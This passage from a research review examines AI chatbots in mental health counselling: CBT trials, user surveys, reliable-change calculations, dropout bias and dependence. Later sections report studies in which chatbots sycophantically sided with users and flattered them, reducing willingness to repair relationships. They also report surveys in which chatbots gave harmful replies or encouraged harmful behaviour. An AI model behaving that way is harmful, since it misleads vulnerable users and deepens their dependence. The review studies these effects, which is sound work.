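Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. These figures are not fully comparable, because the app recorded when people started a ChatMind session, while ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their session. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's extra sign-up step or more rigid format may have put people off. The trial measured only symptoms and well-being, but asking participants whether they felt stuck or uncomfortable might have shown whether the format contributed to the lower completion rate.

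In a smaller experiment, Tang, Kang and colleagues (2025, *CA+*) had 24 people in China talk daily for three days with either GPT-4o under a simple instruction to be supportive or a version that also planned its sessions and kept a profile of the client. Clients of the planning version rated the counselling relationship 47% higher and gave better ratings for goals and approach. Their conversations averaged about 28 minutes, compared with 14 for the simple version.

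Two features of the study make the planning version's advantage less certain. The statistical tests treated each client's three daily ratings as if they came from three different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The groups also differed from the start, as eight of the 12 people with the simple version said they rarely or never had mental health problems, compared with three of the 12 with the planning version. People who have such problems more often may talk longer and value the conversation more, whichever system they use.

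Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, ran a much larger trial of a commercial product. They randomly assigned 227 people to a general-purpose model, the same kind of model with added clinical reasoning software from the company Limbic, or a licensed CBT therapist. Clinicians who didn't know which was which gave the enhanced models CBT scores 43% higher than the plain ones, and also higher than the human therapists. But clients' ratings of the enhanced models were statistically indistinguishable from those of the therapists.

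The company's summary doesn't include clients' ratings of the plain models, so it's unclear whether clients noticed what the extra software added. It describes the trial as double-blind, which normally means clients didn't know which kind of counsellor they had. If so, the equal ratings might not hold for people who know they are talking to a machine, given what Keung and So found. Limbic also reports that 52% of the app's users with the most exposure to the software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Those users chose how to use the app, so those who took part in more structured sessions may already have been more motivated.

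*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by the psychologist Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues, is the most detailed assessment of chatbots' CBT skill in sessions with real people. They gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one CBT session each with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the clients were university students and the sessions lasted 30 minutes. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled the chatbot when to move to the next phase.

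Graduate students then scored the transcripts. The chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. It did not differ significantly from the therapists in the six best studies. The chatbot was better than the therapists at general skills such as showing empathy, but worse at finding the client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to the person.

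That resembles the scores GPT-4o gave itself in Lee and colleagues' simulation, which were high for interpersonal skill and low for CBT strategy. The similarity makes it more likely that the simulated scores reflected a real weakness in the counselling. But the published results are raters' judgements of skill, and neither the abstract nor Dolan's report includes what the 65 students thought of their sessions. Herbener told Dolan that observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

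### When a rise in symptoms counts as deterioration

The student who left sessions more upset had not necessarily deteriorated in the clinical sense, which requires a symptom score to rise over a course of treatment by more than measurement error is likely to explain. Scores vary a little even when nothing has changed, for instance because someone interprets a question differently the second time. The standard way to set the threshold, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described in 1991, is called reliable change:

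Threshold = 1.96 × √2 × *SD* × √(1 − *r*)

*SD* is the standard deviation of people's scores, and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, which is 1 if the scores contain no error and 0 if they contain nothing else. For a scale with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of .84, the calculation has three steps:

1. The typical error in one score is 5 × √(1 − .84) = 5 × .40 = 2 points.
2. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √2 × 2 = 2.83 points.
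3. If nothing has really changed, about 95% of differences will be within 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.54 points in either direction.

The threshold is therefore about 5.5 points. If the scale has only whole-number scores, a person's score must worsen by at least 6 points to count as deterioration.

The PHQ-9 had a reliability of .87 in Kuta and colleagues' trial, and the trial's published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 5.7. These figures give a threshold of about 5.7 points for reliable change in one person, more than twice the average benefit of either chatbot. The average benefit can still be real, because individual measurement errors largely cancel out in a group. But averaging can also hide people who got worse. If three of the 44 ChatMind users had got 8 points worse while the other 41 improved by 3, the group would still have improved by more than 2 points on average. Kuta and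 colleagues report averages but not how many people in each group got reliably worse.

Even a proper count of people who got worse needs a comparison group. About 2.5% of people whose condition hasn't changed will cross the threshold for deterioration by chance, or roughly one person in a group of 44, and others would have got worse without any treatment. The method also misses deterioration in some people who are already very ill. Someone who starts at 22 on the PHQ-9 can't score 6 points higher, because the scale stops at 27.

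Feeling worse after one session is much simpler to report, because the client compares how they feel now with how they felt an hour ago. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so one bad hour hardly affects the score. As Nadia's case shows, session reactions and symptoms can move in opposite directions, so a trial has to measure both.

### The people and questions missing from the trials

Most of these studies excluded people with severe distress, who may be more likely to react badly. There are good ethical reasons to exclude them when a chatbot is untested, but the results therefore apply mainly to people with milder problems. Many studies also lost or removed participants who didn't finish.

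| Study | Who could not take part | Whose reactions are missing | Closest questions to a hindering reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | People with recent suicidal thoughts or experience of domestic violence | Anyone who broke off the conversation with Amanda | Generic replies, comfort, suitability of solutions |
| Keung and So | People with a diagnosed mental disorder | 20 who dropped out and 27 who chatted for less than 40 minutes | Fit of the approach, harmfulness |
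| Kian and colleagues | People with moderately severe or severe depression | Four who left the study | Anxiety after each session, open interviews |
| Kuta and colleagues | People in psychiatric treatment | Anyone who skipped the final questionnaire | None |

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, is an exception. *The Digital Mirror*, an article on generative AI in mental health care, reports that the trial tested one month of treatment in 210 patients with conditions including depression.

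Missing participants matter because some may have left because of the session. A client who feels stuck or dislikes a suggestion can close a chatbot more easily than walk out on a therapist. Vowels and colleagues removed 61 people who had started the study, including some who stopped talking to Amanda and others who had technical trouble or didn't finish the survey. The high ratings therefore exclude anyone who stopped because they disliked the conversation.

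Leaving out people who quit early could have raised the average rating in Keung and So's experiment. The 110 people in the analysis rated the chatbot's helpfulness at about 4.5 out of 7 on average. If the 47 who dropped out or ended the chat early had all given it a 3, the average would have been about 4.1, close to neutral. Some of them probably left for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the true average may be higher, but finding out would require asking them.

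The number of dropouts in Kuta and colleagues' trial is unclear. According to the article's text, 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final questionnaire, but the participant table lists 66% of that group as dropouts. The researchers received no reports of safety incidents, which is reassuring about emergencies but provides little evidence about milder harm, since participants might not think to report it unless asked.

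Clients can find a chatbot very easy to use and still feel stuck, so questions about satisfaction or ease of use can't fill the gap. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study without a comparison group. Students used a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude between group therapy sessions. The 17 who finished rated its usability at 85 out of 100, although they typically sent or received only 15 messages in about five weeks. In a group interview, students liked how accessible and non-judgemental the chatbot was but found it poorly adapted to them.

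## Surveys and interviews with people who already use chatbots for support

Most people who discuss their problems with a chatbot do so outside trials. They choose the chatbot themselves, usually a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, and decide when to use it and when to stop. Most of those who answer surveys say it helps them, but in interviews and written answers they also describe bad experiences. Some resemble the hindering reactions on the SRS-3-B, but its four statements don't cover the others.

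### Belgian volunteers and German patients

Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed people in Belgium who had used chatbots for mental health support. They were 276 members of the public, who responded to calls on LinkedIn, in newspapers and magazines, and at lectures, and 73 applied psychology students. Four members of the public skipped the questions in the table, so its percentages are out of 272 and 73.

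| Answer | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Rather or very helpful | 218 (80%) | 39 (53%) |
| Neutral | 50 (18%) | 24 (33%) |
| Rather or very unhelpful | 4 (1%) | 10 (14%) |
| Had a negative experience | 30 (11%) | 3 (4%) |
| Would probably or definitely recommend it | 122 (45%) | 13 (18%) |

The 30 people with negative experiences mainly described feeling misunderstood, sycophancy (the chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user), bad effects in real life, unwanted topics that kept coming back, and wrong information. The article doesn't give a count for each type.

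People evidently distinguished between "unhelpful" and "negative". Only four members of the public found chatbots unhelpful, so at least 26 of the 30 who reported a negative experience still rated chatbots as helpful or neutral. Ten students found chatbots unhelpful but only three reported a negative experience, so at least seven did not count an unhelpful conversation as a negative one. Someone who often left a conversation feeling stuck might therefore have answered "no" to the question about negative experiences.

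Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, found less enthusiasm at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany. They surveyed every new patient over six months, so the sample depended less on who volunteered. Of the 812 patients who said whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health, 245 had, and 185 of those rated the experience on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the chatbots 72 for being understandable, 59 overall, 57 for usefulness, 54 for making them feel emotionally understood and 50 for trustworthiness.

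Some patients gave high ratings for feeling emotionally understood and others gave low ones, so the average is misleading. Diel and colleagues suggest that some people attribute feelings to a machine more readily than others do. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because a patient who found the replies sensitive could still object to the idea that software had understood them.

Patients were more critical of chatbots in a crisis. Of the 197 who answered this question, 121 had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those (68%) had found it unhelpful. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis. They could answer only "helpful" or "not helpful", so the 82 may include some who were harmed and others who just got nothing useful.

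The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the 80% in Belgium and the average of 59 in Essen don't measure the same thing. Differences in recruitment could also easily explain part of the contrast, since people who like chatbots may be more willing to answer a call for chatbot users.

### Fear of opening up to a person

Some people choose a chatbot because it is not a person. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 395 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for emotional support. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. When asked about human therapy, 74 users mentioned shame, stigma or fear of judgement. One was "terrified of the idea of opening up to someone real".

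These 74 people rated Ash about 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than the other users, after adjustment for age, gender and comfort with discussing mental health. The link appeared only among people who had already been in therapy, so fear of the unknown probably doesn't fully explain it. Some had found their therapists dismissive or even harmful, which might make almost any alternative look good.

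Discomfort with disclosing a problem differs from intervention discomfort, which is discomfort with the counsellor's suggestions. A man who can't bear to tell a therapist about his drinking may easily tell a chatbot, but still dread its suggestion that he talk to his wife.

The ratings of Ash are also less informative than they look. The survey asked how much people believed Ash could help, so the ratings partly reflect expectations. The company's records showed no sessions for about 22% of the 395, although some may have signed up with a different email address. People who mentioned shame gave Ash higher ratings but did not use it more often. Those who had trouble affording a therapist had 70% more sessions, and those who had trouble finding one had 64% more.

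Sentio, a California nonprofit that trains therapists, surveyed 499 American adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model (*ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, 2025). Of these, 243 had used one for mental health support, and 63% of them said it had improved their mental health. Among those who had also seen a human therapist, about three-quarters rated the chatbot as equally helpful or better. Sentio points out that people who avoid language models could not take part and might have judged them more harshly.

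Sentio also reports that 9% had received a harmful or inappropriate reply, but it is unclear whether this means 9% of all 499 people surveyed or of the 243 who had used a chatbot for support. The breakdown by type of reply is consistent with either 44 people in the whole sample or 22 of those who had used a chatbot for support. Four people said that a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour. Sentio gives this as less than 1%, which is correct for the whole sample, but it would be 1.6% of those who had used a chatbot for support.

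### Complaints that match the four hindering reactions

None of these studies used the SRS-3-B, but people's own words often come close to its statements. Some of these words come from an analysis by Sentio (2025) of 243 written accounts of using chatbots for support. The accounts are apparently from the survey just described, because the number is the same and some quotations appear in both publications. Others come from the criticism that 42 of the Ash users wrote.

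*Therapeutic stuckness.* Eight of the 42 critics said that Ash did not challenge their beliefs or offer new perspectives. One, who had used it for the same issue as her husband, complained that AI "always sides with the person using the app". Other people may be stuck without noticing. Some patients in Essen repeatedly asked chatbots whether a physical symptom meant a serious illness. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a study of Reddit posts, one user felt briefly better after asking a chatbot but remained uncertain.

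One person in Sentio's survey asked the chatbot a detailed question during a panic attack, and the answer made their symptoms worse. Another felt worse when the chatbot promised to be there for them, because it wasn't a person and couldn't be. These are different problems, since more accurate or careful information might have helped the first person, but a warmer reply might have upset the second even more.

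The clearest examples of intervention discomfort are about being sent elsewhere for help. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten mental health professionals and six people who used chatbots for support. One user was afraid to call a crisis line because it might send the police to her home. She also said suggestions such as taking a walk outside were insensitive to disabled people. Another user mentioned to the chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and felt "infantilized" when it told him to see a doctor. None of these suggestions was a demanding exercise like Nadia's train ride, where discomfort can be part of getting better.

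Eight of the 42 people who criticized Ash said that it lacked focus or direction. In Sentio's accounts, one of the most common complaints was that advice was too general to act on. One person who asked for coping strategies during a depressive episode got the usual tips about exercise and healthy food, along with so much other information that they didn't want to read any of it.

*Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from interviews with 21 American adolescents who injured themselves. One wanted help with a specific situation at a very intense moment, but the chatbot told them to confide in a friend or write in a journal. Several still valued chatbots because they could talk without feeling like a burden to anyone.

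### Dependence, refusals and other complaints

Some users come to depend on a chatbot, and ratings of single conversations can miss this. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American users over six months through interviews, focus groups and, for eight of them, a four-week diary. Most had started with practical tasks such as work or planning and gradually moved on to personal matters. One didn't remember how it had begun and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Participants often recognised the risk of dependence but carried on because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to wear out their friends.

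One of the Reddit users spent more than 12 hours a day talking to AI and neglected sleep, meals and family. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who used AI companions. They reported problems including overreliance, social withdrawal, regret and a loss of agency.

Users also report bad experiences when a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject or abruptly changes it. Developers build in refusals to prevent harm, but the 2025 article *Even GPT Can Reject Me* argues that a sudden refusal can itself hurt someone in distress. One of the adolescents said that AI models made for therapy would not talk about self-injury, though "sometimes I need to talk about it". The users Tang and colleagues interviewed spoke of shame, anger and betrayal. One preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because she could at least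 tell what had happened.

A client might express some of this through the SRS-3-B statement about feeling blocked, but the questionnaire has no statement about being rejected or shamed. Answers would also depend on when clients were asked. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help, and he felt that he was losing a friend. He later thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. He would probably have given that conversation much better ratings later than on the day, when they would have been terrible.

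Several common complaints are about the chatbot itself more than the client's reaction. Among the 42 Ash critics, 17 missed having a human there and 12 said it couldn't pick up cues such as facial expressions or tone of voice. Six found it mechanical or repetitive, five found it too affirming, and four said it forgot or misremembered things. An update can also change a chatbot that someone has grown attached to. One Reddit user who regarded ChatGPT as a close friend wrote, after a switch to a newer model, that "she is not there anymore".

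Users don't complain about some replies that a clinician might see as reinforcing an illness, because those replies are what they wanted. Four patients in Essen, including one with bulimia, described using chatbots to count calories or lose weight.

### Volunteers, memory and the missing comparison

The results of all these studies depend partly on who takes part. About three-quarters of the Belgian public sample were women. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, an American survey whose sample matched the population by age, sex and race, found that 24% of participants used language models for mental health. These users were more likely to be young and male, so the Belgian respondents' complaints may not be typical of all users.

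People who have given up on chatbots are especially likely to be missing from these studies. Vecchione and colleagues, for example, recruited only people who used a chatbot at least weekly. In the Essen study, frequent users gave somewhat higher overall ratings (a correlation of .22). This could be because regular use makes people like chatbots more, or because dissatisfied people stopped using them.

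The answers also depend on memory. The Belgian survey set no time limit, so one person may have been thinking of the previous evening and another of a conversation a year earlier. An upsetting reply is probably easier to remember than a dull one, so such surveys may record anger better than a mild feeling of being stuck. Later events may also change people's opinions, as they did for the man who came to approve of ChatGPT's refusal.

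None of the surveys had a comparison group. In Sentio's survey, 63% of respondents say that chatbots improved their mental health, but some of them might have improved anyway. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many feel better some weeks later whatever they do.

The same problem affects reports of harm. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* describes a Korean psychiatrist who noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. If such a patient reports using a chatbot heavily and getting worse, the relapse may have caused the heavy use. A relapse could also lead to long conversations that then make it worse.

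### Why 11% of users is not 11% of conversations

The Belgian figure of 11% is the share of *people* who remember at least one negative experience. It is easy to misread as the chance that a conversation will go badly, which is probably much lower. Suppose that every conversation has the same small chance *p* of going badly, whatever happened in earlier ones. After *n* conversations, the share of users with at least one bad conversation is:

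Share of users = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Someone who talks to a chatbot once a week for six months has 26 conversations. If 11% of these weekly users had at least one bad conversation, the chance of any one conversation going badly would be about 0.45%, or one in 220. At that rate, about 3% of monthly users and 56% of daily users would have at least one bad conversation over the same six months. The same chatbot would therefore look about 20 times as bad in a survey of daily users as in a survey of monthly users.

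This could be one reason why the Belgian students reported fewer negative experiences than the public did. More than two-thirds of the students rarely talked to a chatbot about their mental health, while 43% of the public sample did so weekly or daily. But with only three such students, the difference may be due to chance.

One person's conversations are not independent of each other, so the true rate of bad conversations can't be calculated from the survey. If the 11% had half of their conversations go badly and everyone else had none, the rate would be 5.5% of conversations, about 12 times as high as in the first calculation. To find the rate, researchers would have to ask people after each conversation, as therapists do with the SRS-3-B.

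The share of conversations about personal matters can be much smaller than the share of people who have them. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. In the American survey, 24% of adults used language models for mental health. These figures can both be true because someone can use ChatGPT for mental health every month and still use it mostly for work.

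*The ChatGPT Effect* found 315 mentions of benefits and 199 of problems in online posts about AI and mental health, and nearly half of the problems were adverse effects. These figures reflect what people chose to write about, so they don't show how many users were harmed or how often.

Even a perfectly accurate rate of harm per conversation would miss harm that builds up slowly, because there may be no single bad conversation to count. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that compulsive use or withdrawal from other people can develop without any obviously unsafe reply.

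### Serious harm that users don't report

The people at greatest risk are rare among users and may be unable or unwilling to answer a survey. According to OpenAI figures cited by Diel and colleagues, more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so this is a little over one user in 900. A random sample of 272 users, the size of the Belgian public sample, would most likely include none of them. We can't tell from the OpenAI figure whether ChatGPT caused or eased the distress.

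Lawsuits and news reports describe cases that surveys of users can't include, such as those in which the user died. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* mentions a lawsuit against Character.AI by the family of a teenager who reportedly died by suicide. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. These accounts don't prove that a chatbot contributed, and journalists tend to choose the most dramatic cases.

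*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared what users and the people close to them report. It analysed 185 accounts of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Everyone had come forward to report harm, so the accounts can't show how common it is. The researchers also could not verify the accounts.

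Social isolation appeared in about 31% of users' own accounts and 84% of those written by other people, according to the published totals. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised their beliefs or behaviour as a sign of illness, appeared in 22% and 60%. Relatives may have written about more severe cases, and their form asked directly about isolation. But a person who has lost insight is also unlikely to report it, and might describe the same conversations as a discovery or a friendship. Four of the accounts by other people described a death by suicide.

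Therapists might notice some of these problems earlier, but they often don't know that a client is using a chatbot. Of the 111 people in the Belgian public sample who were in treatment, 71 had not told their therapist about it.

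## Why a lower discomfort score may not mean more help

GPT-4o had the lowest discomfort score of any counsellor in Lee and colleagues' simulation, but it ranked only in the middle for helpful reactions. The most likely reason is that it asked little of its clients. Among human clients, discomfort is also a poor predictor of how much a session helped, so the difference between the two results needs less explanation. Two other possible explanations are harder to test with simulated clients: that useful therapy can be unpleasant, and that people enjoy agreement even when it doesn't help them.

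### Suggestions that ask little of the client

The questionnaire asks about discomfort with what the therapist suggests, so a counsellor who suggests very little can get a good score. Lee and colleagues' results help test this, because they also ran a version of STEPPER without its planning component, so it had no list of steps to follow. The table compares that version with the ordinary one, both before preference tuning.

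| GPT-4o's rating | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention discomfort | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| Therapeutic stuckness | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| Guidance deficit | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Emotional deterioration | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| Better skills or new ways to cope | 3.37 | 2.41 |
| Realised something new | 3.91 | 3.25 |
| All helpful reactions | 3.66 | 3.19 |
| Choosing and applying a CBT strategy (0–6) | 4.69 | 3.15 |

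Without planning, discomfort fell slightly, but the other three complaints got worse and the coping skills score dropped by almost a full point. An example from the article shows how this can happen. When a client says that money worries ruined an otherwise nice trip, the version without planning replies that anyone would feel anxious in that situation. This reply is sympathetic and gives the client nothing to object to, but it doesn't suggest anything to try. With a similar client, tuned STEPPER proposes slowing down and looking at the thought about the budget.

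Discomfort fell by only 0.16, which is about as much as these scores could change by chance, according to the rough estimate given earlier. Stuckness and coping changed much more. The comparison is therefore good evidence that planning made the sessions more useful, but weaker evidence that it made them less comfortable.

GPT-4o resembles the version without planning. Lee and colleagues had a model label each counsellor's questions and reflections by type. About 76% of GPT-4o's questions asked the client to identify a concrete problem and explore ways to deal with it, and only 8% asked for evidence for or against a thought. For tuned STEPPER, the figures were 16% and 24%. Most of GPT-4o's reflections (58%) repeated the client's feelings back to them. Few people would mind describing their problem to a sympathetic listener, but that is only the first step in CBT.

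The counts don't fully fit this explanation. LLAMA-PSYCH8K also relied heavily on questions about concrete problems (55%), yet its discomfort score was 2.03. CAMEL and the version of STEPPER without planning both used such questions 28% of the time, but CAMEL's discomfort score was higher (2.05 against 1.63). The labels also cover only questions and reflections, so they don't show how often each counsellor told the client to do something.

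Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, found that the chatbots made far more suggestions than the therapists. They wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each, one about a man whose family objected to his girlfriend and one about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to the messages, and in May 2024 the researchers collected replies from seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude and Replika.

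| Average per therapist or chatbot, both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists then read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which. They thought the advice in the family scenario was too directive, and one compared it to the work of a trainee eager to help. These chatbots do not seem to avoid discomfort by withholding suggestions.

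The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they tested chatbots differently. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one counsellor's turn at a time in a CBT session, while the chatbots in the other study wrote long replies to fixed messages. The next message was the same whatever the chatbot had written, so the chatbots' questions were never answered. The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists, which left more room for advice. Relative to length, the therapists made more suggestions, about eight per 1,000 words compared with the chatbots' five.

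The kind of advice probably matters more than the amount. The therapists complained that much of the advice was generic, such as telling the client to eat properly and do something relaxing. A client may find this useless, but is unlikely to dread it. A chatbot could make many suggestions and still cause little discomfort if none of them were demanding. This explanation would also fit the surveys and interviews, in which users often complained that a chatbot's advice was too general to act on. It is still an inference, because nobody has rated how demanding GPT-4o's suggestions were in Lee and colleagues' sessions.

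A general-purpose model can behave differently. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), seven peer counsellors spent a year refining the CBT instructions for a language model. Three clinical psychologists then compared 27 text sessions led by human peer counsellors with 27 sessions in which the model replied to the same clients' messages. The model kept to CBT methods more closely than the peer counsellors did, but it collaborated less, tended to dominate the conversation with long replies and sometimes imposed standard solutions too rigidly. The clients had written their messages to a human counsellor, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to the model. But clients might well report more discomfort with a model that behaves like this than with GPT-4o under Lee and colleagues' short instruction.

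### Useful sessions can be unpleasant

Psychotherapy researchers distinguish between how valuable a session was and how pleasant it was. The Session Evaluation Questionnaire, one of the questionnaires Řiháček and colleagues used to check the long version of their scale, measures the two separately. Clients rate the session on seven-point lines between pairs of opposite adjectives. Some pairs measure depth, which is whether the session felt powerful and valuable or weak and worthless. Others measure smoothness, which is whether it felt comfortable and easy or tense and difficult. A session in which a man first admits that he is afraid of his own temper might be deep but rough, while a friendly chat about his week would be smooth but shallow.

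In exposure therapy, an established treatment for phobias and panic, clients face what they fear in small steps, as Nadia did with the train, and find out that the disaster doesn't happen or that they can bear the fear. A counsellor who never suggested anything uncomfortable could not offer this treatment. Řiháček and colleagues warn that a client's rating of a reaction doesn't necessarily match the reaction's role in the treatment, and cite research on events that clients found unpleasant but helpful in the long run.

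This makes discomfort acceptable in some useful work, but it doesn't show that discomfort is a sign of useful work. Human clients' answers give little support to that stronger idea. In the first study of the scale, clients who reported more hindering reactions rated their sessions as less deep (a correlation of −.48). If bad reactions usually came from difficult but valuable work, the correlation should have been close to zero or positive.

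That result combines all the hindering statements. The third study has figures for discomfort alone. Its correlation with how emotionally involved clients became in their problems during the session was −.07, so clients who had faced something upsetting were about as likely as anyone else to be uncomfortable with the therapist's suggestions. The measure of emotional involvement was not very reliable, so the study may have missed a weak relationship.

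The simulated sessions don't fit the idea well either. GPT-4o estimated that the clients of LLAMA-PSYCH8K and CAMEL left in a slightly better state than GPT-4o's own clients, though they apparently disliked the suggestions more. If these CBT models had led clients through painful work, we might expect those clients to feel worse at the end. Lee and colleagues' list of CBT strategies does include gradual exposure, but a client in a text session can only imagine or plan the frightening step.

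If some discomfort is productive, clients who accept a frightening but well-chosen task should be better off some weeks later than clients who received only sympathy. Lee and colleagues simulated one session per client and nothing afterwards, so their scores can't confirm or refute this prediction.

### Agreement that does the client no good

A chatbot can also keep clients comfortable by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had voted that the writer was at fault in every case, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

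In one of their experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with participants who used a non-sycophantic version, those who used a sycophantic one were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

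In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and were rated 9% higher in quality. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment to the journal version of the article. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and the others that it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly change the reply's effect on their judgement. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In the imagined disputes, however, forum users had voted against the person whose role the participants took.

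Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 American adults and assigned most of them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o for 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people, and their general emotional well-being was no different.

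In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

These experiments show that people can like replies that aren't good for them. But they don't fully explain GPT-4o's scores in the simulation, because sycophantic chatbots got higher ratings for helpfulness and GPT-4o's were only average. The difference may come from what people value about agreement. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the sycophantic version clearly higher than the neutral one for understanding and validation, but not for practical advice and new perspectives. Similarly, GPT-4o's clients in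 the simulation felt well understood but gained little insight and few coping skills. Most of the helpful statements on the SRS-3-B are about gains like insight and coping skills, so a merely agreeable counsellor would get a middling average.

The other possibility is that flattery affects a model's ratings less than a client's. The model rates the conversation from outside, and might detect that a pleasant reply offers nothing new. Human clients might therefore have rated GPT-4o as more helpful than the simulation did. Their questionnaires would then show low discomfort with higher helpfulness instead of the seemingly contradictory average score, even though they had gained nothing more from the sessions.

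The practitioners in Scholich and colleagues' study saw both good and bad in chatbots' warmth. They praised replies that acknowledged how hard the client's situation was, but were less happy when Pi described the behaviour of the client's girlfriend as "anger and threats" and told him he deserved someone who respected and supported him. One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend, since the chatbot had heard only one side. The client might have felt comfortable with the reply.

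A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a self-described mental wellness practitioner who considered ChatGPT's affirmation healing. This person admired a reply saying that it took immense courage to seek support, which encourages the user without endorsing any doubtful belief. Another user, however, worried about people who drift away from their friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them that their own path is right. A good counsellor can accept a client's feelings and still question the conclusions the client draws from them, as CBT requires.

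We also don't know whether GPT-4o was sycophantic in Lee and colleagues' sessions, because nobody measured it. It seems more passive than flattering in the published examples, where it acknowledges that the clients are worried but doesn't agree that they are bad friends or irresponsible people.

### How much is there to explain?

Lee and colleagues seem to expect lower discomfort to bring more perceived help, since they remark that the general-purpose models "do not translate this advantage" into higher helpfulness. But this advantage is small. GPT-4o's discomfort score was 0.23 points below tuned STEPPER's, which is 0.22 standard deviations of human clients' answers. Among those clients, discomfort correlated at −.25 with the benefit they felt in the session. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain in benefit of about 0.06 standard deviations, far too little for anyone to notice.

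The same calculation for stuckness gives a larger result in the other direction. GPT-4o's score was 0.58 points higher than tuned STEPPER's, or 0.49 standard deviations, and the correlation with benefit was −.42. The expected loss of benefit is therefore about 0.21 standard deviations, nearly four times the expected gain from lower discomfort. These estimates are rough because the human correlations describe differences between clients, not between counsellors. But if they are approximately right, we should expect tuned STEPPER to be rated as more helpful despite causing slightly more discomfort.

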